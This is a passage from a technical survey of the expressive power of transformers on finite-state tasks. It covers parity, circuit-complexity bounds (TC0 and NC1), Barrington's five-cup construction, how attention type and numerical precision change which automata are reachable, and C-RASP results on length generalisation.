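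Their transformer adds an extra symbol at position 0, where it gives its answer, and lets every position attend to the whole input. Let n be the number of positions, including the extra one, and k the number of 1s. The vector at position i contains the number i/n and a second number that is +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones. In the first layer, uniform attention supplies every position with k/n and 1/n. The feedforward network then computes

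(1/n) · [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)],

which is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. In other words, the network uses its own positions as a number line and marks the number of 1s on it. The remaining job is to find out whether the mark is at an odd or an even position. Two heads in the second layer read the mark, one with more weight on odd positions and the other with more weight on even ones, and the network subtracts the second reading from the first. The difference s is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. When n is even, its size is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly each head prefers its own positions.

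For the string 01101, n is 6 and k is 3, so the mark is at position 3. With c = 1, s is about 0.042, and the network assigns "odd" a probability of 0.51. With 1,000 positions, the probability for an odd string is 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes. But its cross-entropy, which measures how badly the probabilities fit the answers, approached one bit per string, the same as assigning each answer a probability of 0.5.

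They restored the confidence with layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. An added layer sets every entry to zero except s and −s. Normalisation then scales this vector to a fixed size, however small s was, and a final multiplication brings the probability as close to 0 or 1 as desired. However, all common implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If s is around a millionth, its square is around 10⁻¹², which is negligible next to an ε of 10⁻⁵. With ε above zero, Hahn's lemma applies again, and the measured cross-entropy again rose with length, though more slowly.

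The theorem about hard attention still holds, as does the lemma about soft attention for networks with fixed weights and a positive ε, which include those used in practice. Neither result shows that soft attention can't recognise parity, though Hahn's paper is sometimes read that way. Chiang and Cholak add that confidence is a poor measure of what a network can express, since it can depend on a detail as small as ε. Hahn also pointed out that his results are asymptotic, and that for any maximum length one can build a transformer that makes no mistakes on inputs up to that length.

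The shrinking influence of single symbols still causes trouble in training. Chiang and Cholak never managed to train a transformer on parity, and they had mixed results even with the language of strings that begin with 1. To recognise that language, a head has to concentrate on the first position. If that position's score exceeds the n − 1 others by c, its weight is e^c/(e^c + n − 1), so a value of c that is large enough for short strings is too small for long ones. In one simple network they analysed, the right answer is guaranteed only if c exceeds log(n − 1), which is 2.2 for n = 10 and 6.9 for n = 1,000. Transformers trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than chance at length 1,000. When Chiang and Cholak multiplied all attention scores by log n, the networks classified the long strings perfectly, whatever length they had trained on. The same change also helped a translation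 system trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, raising its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

### Transformers as threshold circuits

Soft attention can express parity, then. To find finite-state tasks that it probably can't express at fixed depth, we need some circuit complexity.

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. It has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at all lengths takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Problems in the class TC0 can be solved by circuits of constant depth in which the number of gates is polynomial in n. These circuits may use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and test whether at least some number of them are 1. For problems in NC1, the depth may grow with log n, but each gate has only two inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

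Parity is in TC0. For each j from 1 to n, a threshold gate computes T_j, which is 1 if the input contains at least j ones and 0 otherwise. In the list T_1, not T_2, T_3, not T_4, and so on up to n, the number of true entries is n/2 (rounded down) if the input has an even number of ones, and one more than that if it has an odd number. A final threshold gate can tell these two cases apart.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can simulate every log-precision transformer of fixed depth. Their proof uses the fact that a vector of c log₂ n bits, where n is the input length, has only 2^(c log₂ n) = n^c possible values. A circuit of polynomial size and depth 3 can therefore compute any function of such a vector with a lookup table. These tables compute the attention scores, the division that turns scores into weights, and the feedforward network.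 The attention sum needs a different circuit because it combines n numbers instead of one or two, but threshold gates can add n short numbers in constant depth. If that depth is D, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)d, which does not depend on n.

The proof treats the attention and feedforward functions as arbitrary tables, so the bound holds for every setting of the weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that one program, using very little memory, can print the circuit for any input length n. Without this property, called uniformity, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated and have the answers to undecidable problems built in, which would make the class hard to compare with ordinary algorithms. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) later extended the bound to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice, so adding bits is not a practical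 way around it. Writing out intermediate steps may be, since the bound does not cover a model that reads back its own output.

Merrill and Sabharwal see the limit as a consequence of parallelism. With enough processors, a computer can solve any problem in TC0 in constant time, and transformers are easy to train at scale because their computation has this form. They speculate that any architecture as easy to parallelise will have similar limits.

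### Barrington's theorem and the five-cup game

In 1986 David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a five-cup game. This is surprising because a game with only five cups seems too simple to express all of those problems.

Take the rearrangements 23451 and 31524, in the notation where each digit gives an object's new place. The rearrangement 51234 undoes 23451, and 24153 undoes 31524. Applying

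23451, 31524, 51234, 24153

in this order gives 35214, which leaves no cup in its original place. Now let one bit x switch 23451 and 51234 on or off, and let another bit y do the same for 31524 and 24153. A rearrangement that is off becomes 12345, which does nothing. If x is 0, only 31524 and 24153 are left, and they cancel. If y is 0, the other two cancel. So the cups end up as 35214 if x and y are both 1, and stay where they were otherwise. Four moves have computed "x and y".

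We can nest this trick because the result 35214, like 23451 and 31524, moves the five cups in a single cycle. After relabelling the cups, we can replace a single move in a larger sequence with the whole four-move sequence. One extra fixed move at the end swaps the two outcomes, which gives "not", and "and" and "not" are enough to build any formula. Each level of "and" makes the sequence four times as long, so a formula with log₂ n levels becomes about 4^(log₂ n) = n² moves, which is still polynomial in n.

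With three cups, the nesting stops working. Combining two different swaps in the same pattern rotates the row, but combining two rotations leaves every cup where it started, because the order of rotations doesn't matter and they cancel. A group is solvable if, after some fixed number of levels, the pattern always produces the do-nothing move. The group of rearrangements of five cups is not solvable, so the pattern can be nested to any depth and still move the cups.

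If a transformer of fixed depth could track five cups at every length, TC0 circuits could too, and by Barrington's rewriting they could solve every problem in NC1. TC0 and NC1 would then be equal. Liu and colleagues state that if the two classes differ, no log-precision transformer with constant depth and polynomial width can simulate a non-solvable automaton once the input is long enough. They also built constant-depth shortcuts for every solvable automaton, so under the same assumption the solvable automata are exactly those that have such shortcuts.

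An automaton that is not solvable can have as few as five states. Four are too few, because every group of rearrangements of four objects is solvable. In the example above, the five states are the possible places of the first cup, which ends at place 3 if both bits are 1 and at place 1 otherwise. The number 60 that also appears in this literature is the number of elements in the group A5. A network that solves the word problem for A5 tracks all five cups at once and has 60 possible answers at each step.

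All of these limits depend on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ, which nobody has proved. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) still states the limit on state tracking under that assumption. Hahn's theorem about hard attention needs no unproved assumption. He noted that a comparable theorem showing that soft attention can't evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ, and so may be very hard to prove.

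Merrill, Li and colleagues cite a theorem about fixed-depth transformers with averaging hard attention that receive polynomially many blank symbols after their input. The blanks give them more positions to compute with. These transformers recognise exactly the languages in TC0, so they can track five cups if and only if TC0 equals NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers as evidence about whether TC0 equals NC1. If a transformer learned a task that is thought to separate the classes, and made no errors on harder instances than any in its training, that would hint that the task is in TC0.

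I would not expect complexity theorists to be much moved by this, since finite experiments say little about unbounded lengths.

### One network for every length, or one for each

What does a theorem about unbounded lengths tell us about a model with, say, 32 layers? Much depends on the order of two phrases, "there is" and "for every":

- There is a network that, for every length n, tracks five cups correctly on inputs of length n.
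- For every length n, there is a network that tracks five cups correctly on inputs of length n.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, there are finite automata that no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can simulate at every input length. We can simulate them by building a separate network for each length n and letting the depth grow in proportion to log n, as in the logarithmic construction. If we build a new network for each length but keep the number of layers fixed, the theorem of Liu and colleagues implies, under the same conjecture, that the width must grow faster than any polynomial in n.

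Like other impossibility theorems about unbounded lengths, this one doesn't give a length at which a 32-layer model must fail. If the classes differ, the number of layers must grow with the input length n, but the theorem doesn't show that it must grow as fast as log n.

The constructions do give numbers for how many updates a given depth can certainly handle. If every layer doubles the span of updates that each position covers, 16 layers cover 2¹⁶ = 65,536 updates and 20 layers cover 1,048,576. These figures hold if the updates arrive one per position, the weights suit that particular length, and the network has nothing else to do. Under those conditions, depth seems unlikely to be a practical obstacle, since few people will ask a model to follow a million swaps. A language model, however, also needs layers to work out from the text which updates took place and to turn the final state into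 an answer.

The overheads can be large even in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula requires 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of length n, so 16 layers are guaranteed to handle only up to four symbols, and 20 layers only up to eight. For lengths between eight symbols and a million, the theory leaves most questions about 20-layer networks open, and we have to look at what happens in training.

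### How much depth and width training needs

In the same 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without loops, on the word problem for A5. Each input was a sequence of elements of A5, and at every position the network had to output the product so far. They varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a fixed width of 512, and the width from 128 to 1,024 at a fixed depth of 6. For each size, they recorded the last position at which the best of several training runs still reached 95% accuracy.

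Training directly on long sequences didn't work. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that while a network still gets early positions wrong, errors at later positions only add noise to training. They therefore started with sequences of length 2 and repeatedly doubled the length, up to 128 or 512 depending on the run.

The depth d needed to reach length n closely followed the line

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

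with an r² of 0.93 (a perfect fit would give 1). An extra five layers or so therefore doubled the length that a network could handle. For width w at six layers, the fit was

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7,

with an r² of 0.98. Here, doubling the width added only about seven positions. According to these two lines, a network of width 512 needs about 16 layers to reach 100 positions, whereas a six-layer network would need a width of about 840,000.

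Width should be a poor substitute for depth, because composing more than two maps at once saves layers but requires a lookup table that grows exponentially with the number of maps. For A5, a table of all pairs has 60² = 3,600 entries. A table of all sequences of four has 60⁴, or about 13 million, and only halves the number of layers.

The table below compares the fitted line for depth with the two theoretical counts.

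| Layers | Length if every layer doubles the span | Length guaranteed at four layers per doubling, plus five | Length reached in training (fitted line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2 | 55 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 8 | 132 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 16 | 313 |

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the measured 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in their construction for networks tailored to one length, and below the 8 in their looped version. They conclude that the trained networks learned something comparable to the construction, though slightly less efficient. The slopes are fairly close, but the trained networks handled much longer inputs than the construction at every depth in the table, partly because 95% accuracy is a weaker requirement than being right on every input. A similar slope is also weak evidence for a similar algorithm, because any method that multiplies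 the reachable length by a constant factor per layer would give a straight line on this plot.

If the fitted line for depth continued, a 32-layer network would reach about 1,000 positions and an 80-layer one about a million. Those predictions go far beyond the data, which cover only seven depths, none above 24. The 24-layer result was also the best of eight runs, while some other depths had only three, so it had more chances to come out well. The claim that width must grow exponentially is based on four widths and lengths of about 9 to 30, and a steep polynomial would fit almost as well over that range.

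The experiments also can't show that the shallower networks lacked the capacity for longer inputs, because gradient descent may well have missed weights that do better. Six layers are enough for 64 updates if each layer doubles the span, but the six-layer networks of width 512 reached only about 23.

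## How the answer depends on attention type and numerical precision

TC0 is an upper bound on what any fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can compute. Which automata a transformer can simulate within that bound depends on how a head breaks ties between positions with equal attention scores, how many bits each number has, and whether a position may attend to itself. Many papers specify these details in a single line of their definitions, and the differences explain why papers place "transformers" in different classes.

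The table gives the known answers for networks with a fixed number of layers, the same weights for all input lengths, causal attention and no position vectors. It also covers two of the running examples. Here, the flip-flop is the language of strings over "write 0", "write 1" and "leave" whose last write is a 1.

| Attention | Precision | Automata covered | Flip-flop | (ab)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
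| unique hard, rightmost wins ties | any | aperiodic | yes | yes |
| unique hard, leftmost wins ties | any | r-trivial | no | no |
| soft | fixed, idealised sum | r-trivial | no | no |
| soft | fixed, sum rounded term by term | aperiodic, if layers can combine freely | yes | yes |
| soft, preceding position only | fixed | definite (the last few symbols decide) | no | no |
| soft, some heads global and some limited to the preceding position | fixed, idealised sum | locally r-trivial | no | yes |
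| soft | mixed | some aperiodic ones (those in C-RASP) | no | yes |
| averaging hard | log | solvable, if TC0 and NC1 differ | yes | yes |

One combination is missing. Nobody knows the exact class for soft attention with log precision.

### Hard attention and temporal logic

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, by Yang, Chiang and Angluin, proves the result in the top row. In these networks, each position attends only to the highest-scoring earlier position, or to the rightmost one if several tie. The proof uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about a position in a string. The simplest statements have the form "the symbol here is a", and others combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "since". The statement "φ since ψ" is true at position i if ψ was true at some earlier position j and φ was true at every position between j and i.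 Logicians have long known that this logic defines exactly the star-free languages, so the proof only has to show that formulas and transformers can be translated into each other.

One attention head can compute "φ since ψ". It attends to the latest earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false, and outputs whether ψ is true there. If it is, φ has held at every position since, so the formula is true. Otherwise φ is false there, so no earlier ψ can make the formula true. Nested formulas take more layers.

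The flip-flop needs only one "since", because the cell holds a 1 just before position i exactly when "leave since write 1" is true at i. For (ab)*, the network has to compare neighbouring symbols, which it can do with "false since ψ". This statement is true only when there are no positions between the current one and the one where ψ was true, so ψ must have been true one step earlier. A second layer then looks for any position where the same letter occurs twice in a row.

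Yang and colleagues can turn a transformer into a formula because a hard-attention head copies from only one position. If m different vectors can occur before a layer with one head, at most m(m + 1) can occur after it, counting the case where there is no earlier position to attend to. Two input symbols therefore give at most 6 different vectors after one layer, 42 after two and 1,806 after three, however long the input is. Each of these vectors can be described by a formula, with "since" used to express the condition that the latest earlier position with the best score holds vector v.

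Small changes to the set-up change which languages transformers can recognize. Yang and colleagues show that if every head lets each position attend to itself, only the stutter-invariant star-free languages remain, meaning those where immediately repeating a symbol doesn't affect whether a string belongs to the language. The flip-flop is still recognizable, since writing the same value twice has the same effect as writing it once. But (ab)* is not, because it contains ab and not aab.

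Position vectors let the networks recognise more languages. With sine waves whose periods are whole numbers of positions, the networks recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve without threshold gates. The added languages depend on position numbers modulo a constant. For example, if a is the only letter, a network can recognise strings of even length by checking whether the last position is even. Hahn's theorem shows that it still can't compute the parity of the 1s in a string that also contains 0s.

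Breaking ties to the left has a much bigger effect. Selim Jerad and colleagues showed in 2025 that the class then shrinks to the r-trivial automata. A head that attends to writes returns the first write in the string. Its choice changes only when a position with a strictly higher score appears, so it never goes back to an earlier choice, and it can change only a limited number of times because there are finitely many possible scores. This rules out the flip-flop, which must be able to switch between 0 and 1 any number of times, and the automaton for (ab)*, which returns to its starting state after every second symbol.

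### Soft attention with a fixed number of bits

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that soft attention with fixed precision also covers exactly the r-trivial automata. The corresponding logic drops "since" and keeps only the weaker operator "past", where "past ψ" is true if ψ was true at some earlier position. This logic can express that a b came somewhere after an a, but not that nothing has overwritten the a in the meantime.

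This happens because small attention weights round to zero, so only a bounded number of positions can receive nonzero weight.

Even "past" is difficult under this limit. A head can check whether an a has occurred by spreading its attention over all earlier a's, but once there are too many, every weight rounds to zero and the head detects none of them. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. The first layer marks each a at which the head still detects an earlier a. It marks only a bounded number of positions, so a head in the second layer can attend to them without its weights rounding to zero.

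As an extreme example, suppose a head can cover only one position, and the string has a's at positions 1, 3 and 5. The first head detects an earlier a at positions 2 and 3 but fails from position 4 onwards, where there are at least two earlier a's. The only a it marks as having an earlier a is therefore the one at position 3. The second head finds that mark from position 4 onwards, so answering "yes" whenever either head does is correct at every position.

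At fixed precision, averaging hard attention and soft attention give the same class of automata. But for unique hard attention, changing the tie-break from leftmost to rightmost expands the class from r-trivial automata to all aperiodic automata.

### Rounding inside the attention sum

The r-trivial result assumes that the order of additions in the attention sum doesn't matter, but on a computer it does. The standard 16-bit floating-point format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. Adding two 1s to 2,048 one at a time therefore leaves it unchanged, but adding the 1s together first gives 2,050.

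Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, work out what this does to the class of automata. Their method treats each attention head as a small automaton. For every query that could occur, the head keeps two running sums and updates them at each new position:

n ← n + exp(s)·v

d ← d + exp(s)

Here s is the new position's score for that query, and v is the position's value. The computer rounds after every step, and the head outputs n/d. With fixed precision, there are only finitely many pairs (n, d) and finitely many queries. The collection of pairs, one for each query, is therefore a finite state, and the past can influence the head's later output only through this state.

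The heads in a layer run in parallel and each layer feeds the next, so the whole network is a cascade of automata like those in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. A cascade of r-trivial automata is r-trivial, and the same holds for aperiodic automata, so checking the pair (n, d) for a single head and a single query is enough to place a whole transformer in one of these classes.

The sum d never decreases, because exponentials aren't negative. It can take only finitely many values, so it eventually stops growing if the same input keeps repeating. After that, each repeat adds the same number to n and rounds the result. This step preserves order, meaning that if one value of n is at least as large as another, it still is after both are updated. Repeating an order-preserving step on a finite set of numbers can't produce a cycle of two or more values, so n also eventually stops changing. The head is therefore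 aperiodic. Without position vectors, soft attention of this kind can't compute parity with any number of layers or heads.

But it can overwrite a stored bit. Suppose d has reached 8,192 in the 16-bit format and n holds a bit, 0 or 1. The scores are all zero, so each input adds 1 to d, but 8,193 rounds to 8,192 and d stays at 8,192. An input with value 4,096 takes n to 4,096 whether the bit was 0 or 1, since 4,097 rounds to 4,096. An input with value −4,096 then takes n to 0, which erases the old bit, and a further input with value 1 stores a 1.

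This mechanism uses rounding errors to implement a flip-flop, although each write takes two or three consecutive inputs instead of one. It stops working if the head ignores every input too small to change d, a variant that Nowak and colleagues call sharp soft attention. They prove that sharp heads can implement only r-trivial automata, in agreement with Li and Cotterell.

The claim that ordinary soft attention reaches all the aperiodic automata is weaker than the limit because it assumes "free wiring", where the steps between attention heads can compute any function on the finite set of possible values. Training also seems unlikely to find a memory that works by adding and subtracting 4,096. The order of summation matters too. If the computer added the terms from the last position to the first, the r-trivial class would turn into its mirror image, which includes the flip-flop because the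 latest write becomes the first when read backwards, and remembering the first write is an r-trivial task.

### Heads that see only the preceding position

To save computation, many models use local attention, which limits some heads to a window of recent positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) shows that local attention can also make a model with global heads more expressive.

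A local head with a window of one attends only to the preceding position. In a network with only these heads, each layer extends the reach by one symbol, so the answer depends only on the last few symbols. Such a network can recognise strings that end in ab, but not strings that begin with a. Global heads at fixed precision can recognise strings that begin with a, but not strings that end in ab. The automata that a network with both kinds of head can implement are the locally r-trivial ones, a larger class than either kind can implement alone.

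The smallest automaton for a language is locally r-trivial unless it has two different states, each reachable from the other, and a non-empty string that leaves both unchanged. The automaton for (ab)* is locally r-trivial. The state that expects an a and the state that expects a b are reachable from each other, but any string starting with a sends the second to the error state, and any string starting with b sends the first there. The flip-flop is not locally r-trivial, because "leave" keeps both 0 and 1 as they are. Neither is the automaton for brackets nested up to two deep, because a matched pair ab returns it to the same level from both level 0 and level 1.

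Local attention therefore rescues (ab)* and not the flip-flop, the reverse of what happens to hard attention when positions can attend to themselves.

Li and Cotterell prove that, without position vectors, transformers with any window wider than one position recognize a smaller class of languages than those with a one-position window. This is because a head that covers the last two positions can't distinguish one from the other. However, a transformer with a one-position window may need k layers to imitate a window of k positions.

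These predictions were tested on networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluated on strings of 41 to 500. Networks without position vectors, and with half their heads limited to the preceding position, made no errors on the six test languages inside the locally r-trivial class. No network was perfect on the two languages outside it. Local heads with windows of two or four failed even on the language of strings that end in *a*. Adding either of two common position encodings didn't make up for missing local heads, and often made results worse.

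The same mixture of heads also gave the best predictions in a small language-modelling experiment on the WikiText-2 corpus. It reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next symbol, by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the position encoding. Li and Cotterell caution that larger models and datasets might behave differently. The formal-language tests are stronger evidence, because the theory had predicted which languages the models would fail on.

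### Averaging attention with log precision

Transformers with averaging hard attention can implement far more automata when precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that every solvable automaton can be implemented by one such transformer, with the same weights at all lengths. Liu and colleagues had already constructed constant-depth networks for these automata, but they needed a new network for each length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the TC0 bound excludes all other automata, so these transformers can implement exactly the solvable automata.

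The proof builds a flip-flop and a modular counter and stacks copies of them following the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. The flip-flop takes one layer, which again gives later writes higher attention scores. Scores that differ at every position need more bits as the input grows, so this method doesn't work at fixed precision.

The counter modulo a prime p takes eight layers and reuses Merrill and Sabharwal's division method, which works only for numbers no larger than the current position. A running total can exceed the position. For example, with p = 3 and the inputs 2, 2, 1, 2, the total at position 4 is 7. The construction therefore counts each value separately, because no count can exceed the position. In the example, 1 has occurred once and 2 three times. These counts have remainders 1 and 0 modulo 3, so the total has remainder 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, which is the remainder of 7.

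The three-cup game needs two such counters, so this method uses 16 layers for inputs of any length. The construction whose width grew with the number of swaps used four layers.

It isn't known whether soft attention can do the same. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at log precision, soft attention imitates averaging attention exactly if the scores are multiplied by a large enough factor. That factor depends on the length of the input, and the paper leaves open whether soft attention can imitate averaging attention with one set of weights for all lengths.

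### Blank symbols after the input

Svete and colleagues also found that the type of attention stops mattering when the input is followed by polynomially many blank symbols, the padding already described for averaging hard attention. Attention compares pairs of positions, so without the blanks a fixed number of layers can do at most about n² work, where n is the input length.

With this padding and a fixed number of layers, soft and averaging hard attention have the same power. Networks with constant precision solve exactly the problems in AC0, and networks whose precision grows at least logarithmically with input length solve exactly those in TC0. In both results, the weights may change with input length, provided that a simple program using very little memory can generate them. The vector at each position must also hold at least about log n bits in total, enough to number the positions,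 so a network with constant precision must grow wider as inputs get longer.

The flip-flop and (ab)* are in AC0, so a padded network can recognise both even at constant precision. Parity is not in AC0, and a constant-precision network of fixed depth stays within AC0 even if its width grows polynomially in n, because its numbers can't support the unbounded counting that threshold gates need. Repeating a block of layers about log n times lets the padded constant-precision network recognise every language in NC1, which includes parity and all other regular languages.

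Does padding help if width and precision are both constant, as in the fixed-precision rows of the table? That is still unknown.

### How close the idealisations are to deployed models

Li and Cotterell describe soft attention with fixed precision and causal masking as the idealisation closest to practical models. It is closest on these three points, but it differs from practical models in other ways. Deployed transformers usually let a position attend to itself. The theorem assumes that it can't, and Li and Cotterell show that this assumption makes the network more powerful. Most deployed models also have position encodings, which the exact results for soft attention leave out. Nowak and colleagues explain that their method depends on a symbol having the same effect wherever it occurs, which is no longer true once the network also reads the symbol's position.

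The arithmetic doesn't quite match any row either. Fast attention programs typically store numbers in 16 bits and add them up in 32, which is closer to mixed precision. They also process the input in blocks and rescale the partial sums as they go, so the sum d in Nowak and colleagues' analysis need not keep growing.

At realistic input lengths, log precision may again be the better model, because even the standard 16-bit format can represent 1/n for every n up to about 33 million, far more symbols than most transformers receive at once.

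Even so, the r-trivial class matched what trained networks did on short strings. In the local-attention experiments, networks with only global heads and no position vectors failed to generalise perfectly on (ab)*, although no test string had more than 500 symbols. Attention weights that vanish only after millions of positions can't explain why the networks failed on such short strings, so the cause must be something else, probably in how they learn.

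## Which finite-state tasks should carry over to longer inputs

Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that recognises parity at every length, but they never managed to train one to do so. Researchers have tried two ways of predicting which tasks trained transformers will carry over to longer inputs. Some ask how far the weights can move before a solution stops working, which explains much of why parity is hard to learn. Others ask whether a simple counting program can do the task at every length, and this approach now gives a prediction for every regular language.

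### Why parity is a fragile solution

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, start from how strongly a function depends on individual input symbols. Take a random string of n bits and count the positions at which flipping the bit would change the answer. The average of this count over all strings is the function's average sensitivity:

as_n(f) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ_x #{i : flipping bit i of x changes f(x)}.

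Parity has average sensitivity n, because flipping any of the n input bits changes the answer. The function that returns the first bit has average sensitivity 1. Majority outputs 1 when more than half the bits are 1, and its average sensitivity grows as the square root of n and is about 8 for 101 bits.

Chiang and Cholak's parity network uses layer normalisation to amplify a signal that shrinks with length. Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer computing a very sensitive function needs either this kind of amplification or ever larger weights. Let B be the amplification from normalisation, multiplied over all the layers, and let C be a number that grows with the size of the weights. Then

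C · E[B²] ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where E is the average over all strings and H is the number of heads. For parity, going from 100 symbols to 10,000 raises the right-hand side about sevenfold. For majority it doesn't grow at all.

Normalisation amplifies a vector strongly only when its entries are almost equal, so that their standard deviation is close to zero. A small random change to the weights shifts the entries by different amounts, which raises the standard deviation and removes most of the amplification.

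Hahn and Rofin call a solution sharp if small random changes to its weights cause large changes in its output, and they measure sharpness as the average squared change. Suppose the network's answers are +1 and −1 and its width (the number of entries in its vectors) is more than 12 times its number of layers. Then, however small the weight changes are, sharpness on long enough strings is at least the function's average sensitivity divided by the string length, as_n(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity this bound is close to 1, which is the mean squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string.

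Training rarely reaches the exact weights of a perfect solution. A parity network with weights very close to those can be right at the lengths it trained on and still fail on longer strings.

To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, each on a single string length between 4 and 30. They measured sharpness by adding random noise to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the other three functions it barely changed and stayed orders of magnitude lower. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero. The theorem covers networks in which every position can see the whole string, so it doesn't directly apply to causal ones. It also describes the solutions but not how training reaches them.

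Sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because transformers also have trouble with the flip-flop, which isn't sensitive. If "write 0", "write 1" and "leave" are equally likely, only the last write and the inputs after it can affect the answer, which is 1.5 positions on average, however long the string is.

### From short programs to C-RASP

RASP is a small programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues published in 2021. Its operations imitate what attention and feedforward layers do, so a RASP program is roughly a design for a transformer. But Hahn and Rofin point out that parity has a simple RASP program that works at every length, so the existence of such a program doesn't guarantee that a trained transformer will generalise to longer inputs.

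Hattie Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). It limits how programs can use position numbers and, as *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) explains, doesn't allow branches or loops. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that have a short RASP-L program. Their experiments on a range of algorithmic tasks agreed with this. Transformers generalised poorly on parity, addition and copying strings with repeats, for which nobody knew of a short RASP-L program.

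Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, identify two gaps in this work. Nobody had proved a link between programs and generalisation, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so a failure to find a program for parity might only mean that nobody had looked hard enough. They used C-RASP instead, a language of counts and comparisons that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. With C-RASP, unlike RASP-L, one can prove that a task has no program, as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes.

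Each line of a C-RASP program has a value at every position i of the string. Some lines are true or false:

- the symbol at position i is a (or b, and so on);
- "not", "and" and "or" applied to earlier lines;
- a comparison between two numbers, such as C_1 ≤ C_2.

Other lines are whole numbers:

- #[P], the number of positions up to and including i at which line P is true;
- the constant 1, and sums and differences of earlier numbers.

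The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the end. The following program for (ab)* is the simplest case of one that Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give for nested brackets:

1. A = #[a]
2. B = #[b]
3. inside = (A − B ≥ 0) and (A − B ≤ 1)
4. faults = #[not inside]
5. accept = (faults = 0) and (A = B)

The letters alternate, starting with a, exactly when A − B never leaves the range from 0 to 1. On the string abba, the program computes:

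| Line | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| inside | yes | yes | no | yes |
| faults | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | yes | no | no |

It accepts after two symbols because ab is in the language. The second b then takes A − B to −1, and line 4 keeps a record of the fault even though the letters balance again at the end.

A transformer can run this program without position vectors. A head that averages over the string returns A/i instead of A, but dividing both sides of a comparison by i doesn't change the result. The feedforward network compares the two sides, and a later layer counts the positions where the comparison is false.

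Programs in the basic language can't use position numbers. Huang and colleagues also study a version that adds "periodic" tests, such as whether position i is even, and "local" counts, which look only at positions a fixed distance back. Periodic tests allow a program for (aa)*, where membership depends only on length. Local counts allow a program to check whether a string contains bb, which the basic language can't do.

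### Why parity and the flip-flop have no program

Suppose a basic C-RASP program reads a long run of 1s. Each symbol count either goes up by one at every step or stays the same, so any weighted sum of these counts changes at a constant rate, possibly zero, and a comparison between the sum and a constant eventually stops changing. From then on, a count of the positions where the comparison holds also goes up by one at every step or stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the lines that use this count, so after enough 1s every comparison in the program has stopped changing. The parity of the run changes with every 1, so no such program can compute it. The same argument applied to a repeated string shows that every regular language with a basic program is aperiodic.

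The flip-flop is aperiodic, so it needs a different argument, which uses a string of identical blocks. Each block has one "write 1" followed by N copies of "write 0", where N is larger than the sum of the program's coefficients. If a weighted sum changes with each "write 0", the N small changes outweigh the change from the single "write 1", and the sum moves further in the same direction with every block. If it changes only with "write 1", it also drifts, one step per block. If it changes with neither, it stays constant.

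So after enough blocks, the results of all comparisons stop changing, even immediately after a "write 1". If the string ended with a write, the program could still read it from the final symbol, so we end the string with a "leave". Inserting one more "write 1" before the "leave" doesn't change the program's output, but it changes the correct answer from 0 to 1.

A head with hard attention solves the flip-flop by attending to the latest write. C-RASP has no equivalent operation because its counts give every write the same weight, however old. Huang and colleagues prove that neither parity nor the flip-flop has a C-RASP program, even with periodic and local operations.

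### What the guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner will generalise on every task that has a C-RASP program. For each number n, this learner does the following:

1. It considers transformers with room for n symbols.
2. It keeps those that give the right output on every input of length up to n/2.
3. From these, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

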